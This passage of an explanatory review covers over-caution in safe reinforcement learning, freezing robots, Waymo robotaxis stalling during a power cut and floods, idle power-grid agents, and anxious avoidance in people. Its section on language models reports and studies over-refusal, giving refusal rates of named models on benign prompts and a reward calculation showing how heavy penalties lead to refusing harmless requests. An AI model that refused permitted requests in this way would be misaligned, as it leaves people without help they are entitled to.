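| PointGoal1, worst 50% | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| PointGoal1, worst 25% | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| PointButton1, worst 50% | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| PointButton1, worst 25% | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |
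| CityLearn, worst 5% | −1,418 ± 119 | −1,299 ± 57 | 700 ± 39 | 703 ± 26 |

All the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The reward gains on PointGoal1 are 0.4 and 0.7 points. On PointButton1, ORAC met the limit for the worst 50% of runs and WCSAC didn't, but neither met it for the worst 25%. McCarthy and colleagues call ORAC's 1.1-point reward gain there significant, although the two ranges mostly overlap.

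The building results are somewhat better. ORAC improved the reward by about 8% at nearly the same tail cost, and during power cuts it let the temperature leave the comfort band in a smaller share of steps (0.65 ± 0.03 against 0.70 ± 0.04). It still closed only about a seventh of the reward gap between WCSAC and a risk-neutral agent, which scored −606 but broke the limit.

The amount of optimism also matters. McCarthy and colleagues tried five combinations of optimism about reward and cost on PointButton1, and only the one used in the main experiment met the limit of 10. The others had tail costs between 10.3 and 14.3, and two did worse than WCSAC, although they had only four seeds each. Changing how WCSAC calculates CVaR made a larger difference than optimism did, cutting the tail cost on PointButton1 from 25.8 to 13.0. The comparisons on these robot tasks use the improved version.

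*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) offers an explanation for the small gains on tasks of this kind. Removing optimistic exploration from its method barely changed performance on similar navigation tasks. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost because the robots rarely hit hazards, so agents exceeded the cost limit with or without optimism. These agents were not cautious enough, whereas the agent in the maze had overestimated the cost of a safe route.

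### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

ORAC's exploration policy is optimistic about cost, so it can break the limit while it learns. Theorists have designed algorithms that are optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, study small environments where the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each situation. Before each run, it plans as follows:

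1. It adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions.
2. It adds a surcharge to their cost.
3. It considers every model of the environment that is consistent with its data, and chooses the plan and model that together give the most reward while keeping the surcharged cost within the limit.

Choosing a favourable model could make a dangerous plan look safe, so Bura and colleagues make the safety margin large enough to cover any resulting error.

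At first, the surcharges may be so large that no plan meets the limit. In that case, the agent follows a baseline policy whose average cost it knows to be below the limit. As it learns about the situations the baseline visits, the surcharges there shrink until the baseline meets the limit even with them included. From then on, at least one plan always meets the limit, and the agent can use any remaining room under it to try less familiar actions.

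Bura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ for a δ the designer chooses, every policy the agent runs keeps its average cost within the limit. With the same probability, its total regret over K runs is at most proportional to

S × H³ × √(A × K) / g,

ignoring logarithms. Here S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in a run, and g the gap between the limit and the baseline's average cost. Four times as many runs double this bound, so the bound on the average regret per run halves.

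The number of baseline runs in the guarantee grows with 1/g², where g is the limit minus the baseline's cost. If the limit is 5, a baseline that costs 4 needs 16 times as many runs as one that costs 1. An idle policy can serve as the baseline if idling costs less than the limit, whereas the method of Garcelon and colleagues requires a baseline that earns some reward. In both methods, the agent also learns from its baseline runs.

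Optimism about the model matters in practice. An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, has a similar safety guarantee but is optimistic only about reward. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, its pessimism about cost discouraged exploration so strongly that the algorithm kept returning to the baseline for long periods.

The experiments compared the algorithms on a three-state task and a simulated media stream. In the stream, the agent must keep a buffer from running empty while using a fast connection in no more than half of its ten steps, on average. DOPE and OptPess-LP both stayed within the limit. DOPE's regret soon began to grow more slowly, while OptPess-LP's kept growing at a steady rate. An algorithm with no pessimism about cost learned fastest but went well over the limit.

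The safety guarantee limits only the average cost of each policy, so a policy that causes a disaster in 1% of runs satisfies a limit of 0.01 disasters per run. Over 1,000 training runs, such policies would cause about ten disasters. Each run also starts again from the same state, so the guarantee doesn't cover traps. DOPE also depends on counting visits to every situation, which is impractical for a robot with continuous sensor readings.

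### Harm during training

ORAC handles larger problems but offers even less assurance of safety during training. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy at deployment. An agent learning by trial and error has to meet the guard to learn its cost. This is acceptable in a simulator or where mistakes are recoverable, as when a building can warm up again after a cold night. The method is unsuitable for learning from scratch on a real patient or a public road.

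Li and colleagues try to limit the harm directly with COX-Q, which also shifts the agent's usual action but under tighter rules. Where the estimated cost is above the limit, the agent shifts its action only in directions that it expects neither to raise the cost nor to lower the reward. It makes a smaller shift if the full one would bring the expected cost over the limit, and it reduces the largest permitted shift when recent costs have been too high. On simulated walking robots with a speed limit, COX-Q kept training costs near or below the limit, while each of the other off-policy methods exceeded it on at least one robot.

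They also tested it in a driving simulator, where a collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation has a cost of 10 and the limit is 0.01. CAL, one of the methods in the table, does not explore optimistically. The ORAC column shows a version that Li and colleagues built with their own critics. Each method had one training run per scenario, followed by 2,000 test drives.

| | CAL | ORAC version | COX-Q |
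|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions or leaving the road in training, overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Collisions or leaving the road in training, intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| Collisions or leaving the road in training, T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| Test collisions, overtaking | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Test drives out of time, overtaking | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Test drives out of time, T-junction | 17 | 86 | 5 |

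The ORAC version had about two to three times as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q. In the overtaking tests, it collided about as often as COX-Q but ran out of time in 44% of drives. An agent can explore optimistically and still end up too cautious to finish its task. Li and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the directions that improve reward and those that reduce cost. The cost limit of almost 0 may also have contributed, because ORAC's rule puts extra weight on cost at every step if the estimated cost is always above the limit. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

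Capping the cost of exploration has drawbacks too. In the driving tests, Li and colleagues switched off the rule that shrinks the largest step, because under the strict limit it would have reduced exploration to nothing. COX-Q also relies on accurate cost estimates, which the agent doesn't have early in training, so the cap is least reliable then.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, a method that starts with a safe policy. The agent keeps a running total of its cost during each run. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy for the rest of the run. It takes the action if the sum is below the limit and otherwise switches to the safe policy. With a limit of 5 and a cost so far of 1, it would take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 3 but not one with a cost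 of 4.5. As the agent learns about its environment, the pessimistic estimates fall and it can move further from the safe policy.

The agent explores optimistically in a model that it learns from its data, where it can try dangerous actions without harm. It earns extra reward for going where the model is uncertain. A simulated run ends whenever the safe policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what the safe policy would earn from that point. If the safe policy is to stand still, the agent receives little, so it has a reason to find active behaviour that stays within the limit.

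Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent meets the limit on average cost in every training run, and they bound its total regret. They also report better safety and performance than earlier methods on simulated benchmarks, and successful tests on real hardware. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly with the agent's actions, that the agent knows how smoothly, and that the starting policy is safe under every model the agent initially considers plausible.

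That starting policy can come from existing records or from a simulator, so a designer could use ORAC to train a cautious policy in a simulator, where disasters do no harm, and then give it to SOOPER as its starting point in the real world. But if the simulator leaves out a hazard, the starting policy may not be safe, and the guarantee no longer holds.

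## Over-caution in vehicles, power grids and language models

In a training experiment, an engineer can find out why an agent stopped by reading its objective and rerunning the training. When a machine in public use stops, outsiders usually can't tell why. The cause may be a risk-averse objective, a rule to wait for help, or a forecast that exaggerates danger.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot crossing a station hall has to predict where people will walk. When the hall gets crowded, its planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements. The roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 and called it the freezing robot problem.

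*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes part of the problem to an "uncertainty explosion". The planner predicts the area each person might move into and keeps the robot out of all these areas. The areas grow as the planner looks further ahead, and in a crowd they soon cover every route.

Suppose two people walk towards a robot 0.6 metres wide, with 2.5 metres between their centres. The planner reserves 0.3 metres on each side of a person now and another 0.3 metres for every second it looks ahead. The free gap it predicts after t seconds is 2.5 − 2 × (0.3 + 0.3t), or 1.9 − 0.6t metres, which is 0.7 metres after two seconds and 0.1 metres after three. If the planner must find a path that stays clear for the next five seconds, it finds none, although the real gap stays at 1.9 metres as long as the two people walk straight on. If more people follow behind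 them, the planner never finds a clear path.

Standing still fails the same test, because the reserved areas soon cover the robot's position. With no acceptable option left, the robot does whatever its programmers chose for that case, which is usually to stop.

Better forecasts would keep the areas smaller, but Trautman and Krause argued that they would not solve the problem. If five people walked abreast down a corridor with half a metre between neighbours, a planner that knew exactly which paths they would take in an empty corridor would still find no gap wide enough for the robot. A human pedestrian would keep walking, and someone would turn a shoulder or step aside. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the planner can count on people making room. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost* also concludes that robots need such a model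 of shared collision avoidance in dense crowds, and notes that most earlier navigation methods lacked one.

This remedy corrects a false belief without changing the robot's tolerance for collisions. But it creates a new risk, because a child or someone looking at a phone may not step aside.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians are heading, marks the zone in which the robot would freeze or get in people's way, and steers around it. It limits how sharply the robot turns, because a sudden turn could make the sensors lose track of nearby obstacles. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real wheeled robots indoors. In challenging scenarios it cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% and raised the success rate by up to 50%. Those are the best cases, and a robot can avoid a crowd only if it has another route.

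The freezing robot resembles the robust planner that allows for too many possible worlds. Its caution comes from how it forecasts and from a strict rule about where it may go, so the explanation doesn't require a risk-averse objective such as CVaR. Freezing is a mistake in the corridor example because a safe way through exists.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that a car may also ask for a "confirmation check" before it proceeds. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests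 at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. A simple queue shows why the size of an outage matters. If remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute and 40 arrive, hardly any car waits, but if 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. These numbers are invented because Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars when city supervisors asked.

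The backlog may not explain every stoppage. Axios (2025), in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and a car without a connection can't get help at all. The cars also blocked each other. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and its remote helpers treat each car separately.

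Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes each, or at least 50 hours in total. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a March 2026 hearing by the county's transportation authority, instead reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count of stoppages is the safer figure because one car can stall several times. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car by hand, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two themselves.

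The same summary provides the clearest evidence of harm, reporting that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. SFCTA does not report what happened to the patient, so any effect of the delay on their health is unknown.

Getting a car moved was also slow. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle article, quotes the mayor's 5:46 p.m. text message to Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck. Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports, from city data obtained by Fast Company, that one city employee spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, mostly on hold, and that 31 calls from the emergency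 department went unanswered. Even on ordinary days, calls from the city's traffic centre to resolve a stalled car have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024.

A confirmation check is reasonable for one car at one dark junction when the answer comes within seconds. The trouble came from hundreds of cars following the same rule at the same time, just as Stefánsson's three chemicals were each acceptable alone but harmful in combination.

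In theories of learning from a mentor, the mentor answers immediately. During the power cut, answers often came late, and the car stayed in the road by default while it waited, which was unsafe.

In its account, Waymo describes a rule that engineers wrote and does not mention a risk-averse objective. A driving program trained only to maximise its average score would have stopped in the same places if it had to wait for the same confirmation.

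Waymo's product director told the March hearing that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark junctions without asking for help. This removes the requests for help when all the cars would otherwise make them at once. It doesn't settle what a car should do when it meets a surprise other than dark traffic lights.

### Blocked ambulances and flooded streets

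Robotaxis have obstructed emergency crews in other places, though not always through caution. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a deadly shooting in Austin, Texas, inching forward without clearing the way until a police officer got in and drove it off. Waymo told reporters that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* quotes the head of the local ambulance service, who did not believe that the delay affected any patient, since crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds. If the car was turning around, an observer could easily mistake its clumsy driving for hesitation.

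NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a July 2026 announcement by the US road safety regulator, describes a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Some cars blocked ambulances and firefighters, while others drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Making all these cars more cautious might reduce the second problem but worsen the first. In its letter to developers, NHTSA calls the failure a "functional insufficiency" and denies that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". On this view, the remedy is better recognition of emergencies, which would help with both problems.

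Flooding has also led to both too much caution and too little. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and it tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). After a later software update, another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta.

On 18 November 2026 heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and this time some Waymo robotaxis stopped. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the mayor counted at least five stranded cars. One passenger's car sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before Waymo's staff steered it remotely into the right-hand lane.

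The evidence doesn't show that the recall turned reckless cars into over-cautious ones. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. On video, a car disabled by water looks the same as one that stops to avoid deeper water. Only the second could be over-cautious, and stopping might be right if the water ahead is deep.

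Waymo suspended its service around 11 a.m. that day, after cars had already become stuck. The following Monday it suspended service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived, saying it wanted to keep routes clear for emergency crews. Both times Waymo chose inaction, and the company and its passengers lost some trips. But keeping cars in the depot avoids the risk that they will stop at a flooded junction and block everyone behind them.

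Regulators can impose inaction too. On 17 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every state. Its cars now use other roads, which also have risks.

### The agent that never touches the grid

Researchers can replay the same conditions with a bolder agent in a power-grid simulator, but not on public roads. Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which software agents operate a simulated electricity grid. If a line overloads and drops out, its current moves to other lines, which may then overload too, and so on until the grid fails. The agent can prevent this by rerouting power through substations or by changing how much each power station produces.

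*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first competition, in which agents ran a grid for several simulated days in five-minute steps. The simplest baseline was an agent that never did anything. It is still a standard comparison, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that its score is 0 by definition.

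*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) explains the scale used for the 2022 competition. An agent that does worse than the idle agent can score as low as −100. An agent that keeps the grid running through every test scores 80, and can reach 100 by also minimising energy losses and operating costs. The table shows some results on that competition's test grid. The last column assumes the five-minute steps of the first competition.

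| Agent | Score | Median steps survived | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 229 | 19 hours |
| Greedy | 37.9 | 1,014 | 3.5 days |
| Senior, a trained agent | 37.1 | 988 | 3.4 days |
| TopoAgent | 41.3 | 1,232 | 4.3 days |

The greedy agent, which needs no training, simulates the effect of each available action one step ahead and takes the best. It kept the grid running more than four times as long as doing nothing, and Senior did no better. A simple active agent therefore differs much more from an idle one than from a sophisticated one.

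Other experiments had similar results. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) compared several designs on networks with 5 and 14 connection points, each with and without a simulated opponent. The agent that took no action performed worst in all four settings. In the easiest setting, the 5-point network without an opponent, every other design reached the best possible performance.

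*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), which analyses the 2020 competition, reports that about 15 participants scored above 25, the score of the organisers' expert system, on the track that tested robustness. About half as many beat the baseline on the track that tested adaptability. Training against an opponent made agents more robust and eventually better overall. CeSoR similarly benefited from practising in dangerous conditions.

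The programmers wrote the idle agent to do nothing, so its inaction comes from neither risk aversion nor learning. The comparison measures how much permanent idleness harms performance, whatever the cause. Half of the idle agent's runs lasted 19 hours or more, so in a test of only a few simulated hours it would probably look nearly as good as the other agents.

Negative scores matter too, because an agent that keeps making bad changes can fail sooner than one that never intervenes. An operator with an untested agent may therefore be right to prefer inaction for a while. However, these are simulations, and a failed run does not cut off anyone's electricity. On real grids, human operators and automatic protection step in before software has been idle for 19 hours.

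### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Chatbots built on large language models can also fail by inaction. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing a request that sounds harmful but is benign. In a typical case, a programmer asks how to kill a running process and the chatbot lectures them about violence instead of answering.

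Developers train language models partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Suppose a useful answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a harmful answer loses 20. If the model estimates the chance that a request is harmful at p, answering earns (1 − p) − 20p points on average, which is positive only when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. With a penalty of 100, the threshold falls to about 1%. A model that learned to maximise its average score would therefore refuse a request it judged 94% likely to be harmless, even without any added aversion to risk.

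A large penalty is therefore enough to produce over-refusal without a risk-averse objective. The behaviour resembles that of a CVaR agent, but the tests below provide no evidence that a risk-averse objective caused it.

A second cause is that the model overestimates the danger, for example by reacting to the word "kill" in a harmless request. For such a request, p should be close to 0, and even a penalty of 100 would not justify a refusal. Better training data or more context would correct this error, while changing the penalty would hide it.

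One remedy is to penalize refusals. If refusing a harmless request loses 1 point in the example, the model should answer whenever p is below 1/11 (about 9.1%), almost double the previous threshold. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a similar training method. On harmless prompts, the model's reward is the average of two scores, one from a program that rates helpfulness and one from a second language model that checks whether the answer is a refusal. Refusing then lowers the model's reward, but only on prompts that the developers have already identified as harmless.

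### How often models refuse

Tests of over-refusal need harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, an early and widely used set, has 250 of them, plus 200 unsafe requests so that a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench has about 80,000 such harmless requests, generated by software.

Newer models do well on the older tests, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "close to saturated". The study pooled public tests into 7,664 prompts, of which 5,914 were benign. The table shows how many of the benign prompts each model refused, counting a response as a refusal only when two other language models both judged it to be one.

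| Model | Benign prompts refused | Share of 5,914 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 354 | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 394 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 568 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 774 | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,025 | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,403 | 23.7% |

These shares are weak evidence of how often models refuse in everyday use, because people wrote or selected many of the prompts to provoke refusals. They also can't distinguish refusals caused by a heavy penalty on harmful answers from refusals caused by mistaking harmless requests for harmful ones. Anthropic's and OpenAI's smaller models refused more than their larger ones, as one would expect if weaker models are worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. But Google's smaller model refused about half as often as its larger one, so size can't be the whole explanation.

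The refusals are mostly consistent. When the researchers gave each refused benign prompt to the same model four more times, between 2% and 14% of the prompts, depending on the model, received both refusals and answers.

The count also covers only refusals that the model wrote itself. The developer may run a separate program that blocks a request before or during the answer, and another filter may remove the answer afterwards, so a user of Claude Opus 5 may encounter further blocks. Retraining the model would not remove those blocks, just as a less cautious driving program would not have shortened Waymo's queue.

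A yes-or-no count of refusals also misses partial ones. The training method with competing rewards includes a five-point scale where 2 is an answer that hedges or leaves out key details and 5 is a refusal that goes well beyond the request. A model could lower its refusal rate by moving its answers from 3 to 2 without becoming much more useful.

Models that take spoken input do worse on some tests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measured refusals of requests that only seem harmful and found average rates of 66.2% for Gemini-2.5, 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. Without any change to its training, every model refused less often when it also received a written description of the background, so at least some of the refusals came from missing information. Many models still struggled to be both safe and useful, with three averaging below 50 and six between 50 and 60 on a score that combines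 the two.

Refusal rates measure how often a model fails to help, but the harm from a refusal depends on who is asking. A programmer can rephrase the question or look up the answer within a minute. Someone asking which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, or how much of a medicine is too much, may need the answer at once, and harmless questions on these subjects sound most like harmful ones.

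## Models of anxious avoidance as a risk-averse policy

People can also refuse harmless things. Someone with social anxiety may turn down invitations for years, and someone with agoraphobia may rarely leave home. Anxiety is useful in moderation. Raymond, Steele and Seriès (2017), in *Modeling Trait Anxiety*, describe an experiment in which rats that smelled a cat stopped what they were doing and checked for danger, while rats that met a cat froze or ran for their burrows. Clinicians diagnose an anxiety disorder when anxious states are frequent and intense enough to dominate daily life, typically only after symptoms have lasted six months.

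Some researchers explain anxious avoidance with the same models that engineers use for cautious machines. The puzzle is why someone would refuse a promotion because the new job might one day involve giving a speech, if they could decline the speech when the time came. A planner that assumes it will choose well later, as in ordinary Q-learning, ignores any danger it can reliably avoid. If there were a 5% chance that the person couldn't get out of the speech, and giving it would lose them 20 points, the promotion's value should fall by only 1 point.

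Anxious people often avoid things long before any danger. Zorowitz and colleagues identify three features of this avoidance that need explaining: anxious people overestimate threats, their fear spreads to situations ever further from the threat, and their avoidance persists.

### An agent that doubts its own future choices

Zorowitz and colleagues explain all three features with one false belief. Their agent uses Gaskett's β rule, described earlier, so it takes the action it values most at each step but expects to choose badly later, the more so the higher β is. The belief resembles clinical theories in which anxious people doubt their ability to cope with threats. (The paper uses a weight w, which equals 1 − β.)

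In the simplest simulation, an agent moves around an open grid with a reward of 10 in one cell and a loss of 10 in another. At β = 0, every cell except the harmful one has a positive value, even those next to it, because the agent can always walk away and collect the reward. At β = 0.5, negative values spread from the harmful cell. At β = 1, they spread further, and the agent takes a longer route to stay farther from the harmful cell.

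A second simulation used the balloon task, a common laboratory test of risk-taking. A player earns money with each pump of a virtual balloon and can cash out at any time, but loses the money if the balloon bursts first. More anxious players tend to cash out earlier. Zorowitz and colleagues simulated balloons that were likely to burst around the 8th or the 16th pump, and agents with a higher β cashed out sooner.

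A simpler balloon task shows why. Suppose each pump earns 1 point, the balloon always survives five pumps and always bursts on the sixth, and the agent knows this. At β = 0 it stops after five pumps, at β = 0.5 after four, and at β = 0.8 after two. With β = 0.5, the agent expects to lose 2.5 points on average once it has pumped five times, because it gives itself an even chance of pumping again and losing all 5 points. That expected loss is larger than the 1 point it would earn from the fifth pump, so it stops at four.

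In another task, players collect tokens near a sleeping predator that may wake at any moment and take them all. Players slow down as they have more to lose, and more anxious players slow down more. In the model, with a 10% or 15% chance of the predator waking per token, the advantage of collecting another token shrinks as the pile grows, and it shrinks faster for a pessimistic agent. The model does not include reaction times, so Zorowitz and colleagues assume that people act more slowly when an action has less of an advantage.

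The same rule can explain why people reject plans that begin with a large loss, even when a larger gain follows. Suppose one path loses 70 points and then offers a choice between 120 points and nothing, while the other path is worth 0. The first path is worth 50 to an agent that expects to choose the 120 points. To a pessimistic agent with β = 0.5, it is worth −70 + 60 = −10, so the agent refuses it. Other researchers had explained this pattern as pruning, in which people stop considering a path once they see the large loss. To test between the two explanations, Zorowitz and colleagues suggest changing only what follows the loss. If the gain rises to 160, the first path is worth 10 to the pessimistic agent, which now takes it, whereas someone who prunes the path still refuses it because they never consider the gain.

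The model also predicts that the preference for having a choice is weaker in anxious people, or even reversed. Most people prefer an option that lets them choose again later, even if every later option pays the same. An optimistic learner shares this preference because its estimates are noisy. If two equally good options look worth 0.2 and −0.2, it values a choice between them at 0.2. A learner with β = 0.5 values the same choice at 0, and one with β = 1 values it at −0.2. Zorowitz and colleagues simulated 1,000 learners at each level of pessimism and found the predicted pattern, but had not tested it on people.

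Their last simulation addresses depression, which often accompanies anxiety and sometimes follows it. When the agent is pessimistic (β = 0.4), negative values spread across a grid as it learns, until it expects no reward anywhere and stops moving, even though a reward is available and it could avoid the danger. At β = 0, the same learning gives every cell except the harmful one a positive value.

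These simulations show that one assumption can produce many of the patterns, but they don't show that anxious people hold that belief. Zorowitz and colleagues chose the values of β to illustrate the effects and did not estimate them from behaviour. They expect the model to suit generalised and social anxiety best, and say that it doesn't cover the compulsions of obsessive-compulsive disorder or the memory disturbances of post-traumatic stress disorder.

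### Avoidance as the best policy for an extreme objective

An agent can also avoid harmless situations without any false beliefs. Gagne and Dayan use conditional value at risk (CVaR) to model avoidance in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (2022). Their earlier conference paper, *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning* (2020), attributes avoidance to exaggerated risk preferences that differ between individuals. On this account, an avoidant person plans correctly, but for an objective that depends only on the worst small fraction of outcomes.

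An invented example shows how behaviour changes with α. Someone wants to visit a friend, and the visit is worth 10 points. Walking across a field subtracts 1 point for effort and has a 5% chance of meeting a dangerous dog, which subtracts another 20. Taking the road subtracts 4 points and has a 1% chance of the same encounter. Staying at home is worth 0.

| α | Field | Road | Home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
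| 1 | 8 | 5.8 | 0 | field |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | road |
| 0.05 | −11 | 2 | 0 | road |
| 0.02 | −11 | −4 | 0 | home |

The walker crosses the field if α is above about 0.27, takes the road if it is between 0.033 and 0.27, and stays at home below that. The odds are the same in every row, and the walker knows them. At α = 0.2, the detour loses 2.2 points on average and looks like ordinary prudence. At α = 0.02, the walker gives up a visit worth 8 points on average, which looks more like a disorder, although only the degree of caution has changed.

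This account also predicts that caution should vary with recent luck. In *Peril, Prudence and Planning as Risk, Avoidance and Worry*, a seminar on the same work, Dayan linked CVaR to "justified gambler's fallacies". The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. An agent that applies CVaR once, at the start, can act as if it believed this while judging the odds correctly, because keeping to its plan may mean becoming bolder after bad luck, as in the earlier junction example.

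### Worry as planning for the worst cases

Clinical theories describe worry as a misguided attempt to plan around distant or imagined threats, according to *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*. Gagne and Dayan instead treat it as correct planning under an extreme objective. Mahajan and Seymour combined CVaR with a theory of replay, the brain's rehearsal of possible experiences without acting on them.

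*Exploring replay* explains this theory, which Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018. An agent stores a value for each action and, when it has time, uses its model of the world to recalculate these values one at a time, starting with the most useful recalculation. Usefulness is gain multiplied by need. Gain is how much the agent would benefit from changing its action in a situation, and need reflects how often it expects to be in that situation. A recalculation that leaves the agent's choice unchanged has no gain.

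Suppose the walker's stored values ignore the dog, so the field is worth 9, the road 6 and home 0. At α = 1, thinking about the dog lowers the field to 8 and the road to 5.8. The walker would still cross the field, so the thought has no gain. At α = 0.05, thinking about the dog in the field lowers the field to −11, and the walker switches to the road. Thinking about the dog on the road then lowers the road to 2, but the walker still takes it. At α = 0.02, this second thought also changes the choice, because it lowers the road to −4 and the walker stays at home. A more risk-averse agent therefore has more bad outcomes that are worth thinking through.

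An extreme objective can also increase need. The dog appears on 5% of field crossings, but at α = 0.05 those crossings make up the entire tail. If the agent calculates need from the tail alone, planning what to do when the dog appears becomes 20 times as important.

The agent in this example stops worrying once no further thought would change its plan, so the example does not explain worry that lasts for months. For worry to last that long, thoughts would have to keep becoming useful again, perhaps because stored values fade or because each thought corrects a value only partly. New situations would also give the agent more to think about, especially if its α is very small, since nearly every activity carries some slight chance of serious harm.

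Animals replay paths into places where they have received a shock, so replaying bad outcomes is not itself a sign of unusual risk aversion. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* reproduces this with a simulated agent on a track of 20 positions. The agent first explored the track, favouring the half where the shock would later occur, and then received a single shock. Because of its past experience, its replays entered the shock zone, and it learned from them to avoid the zone.

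### Why avoidance protects a mistaken fear

Neither account alone explains why mistaken fears last for years. An agent that doubts its own choices would gather evidence against that doubt each time it came near danger and coped. A CVaR agent that knows the true odds has no mistake to correct, but people have to estimate the odds, and the odds of rare disasters are hard to estimate. Both kinds of mistake can last if people avoid the situations that would correct them. Zorowitz and colleagues note that avoidance maintains anxiety in this way, because people who stay away never learn that the threat doesn't occur.

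The organisational learning researchers Jerker Denrell and James March described the general mechanism in 2001. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one.

Suppose a learner can choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays +3 or −2 with equal chance. The gamble is better, with an average payoff of +0.5. The learner tries it once and then always picks whichever choice has the higher estimated value. If the first result is −2, which happens half the time, the learner takes the sure 0 from then on and never finds out that the gamble is better.

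The learners that start with +3 keep going, but some give up later. For example, results of +3, −2 and −2 average about −0.33. If every learner quits as soon as its running average falls below 0, about three-quarters of all learners eventually abandon the better option.

The errors are one-sided because the learner only gets data on the options it chooses. It keeps trying an option it overestimates, so that estimate falls, but it stops trying one it underestimates, so that estimate stays too low. The learner looks timid even though it is risk-neutral and started with no false belief.

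Requiring more attempts reduces the problem. If the learner has to try the option five times before judging it, the chance that its average is below 0 is 19% instead of 50%, and after fifty attempts it is about 6%. More attempts wouldn't help a strongly risk-averse agent. The option's CVaR is negative for any α below about 0.83, so an agent with α = 0.5 would take the sure 0 even if it knew the exact odds.

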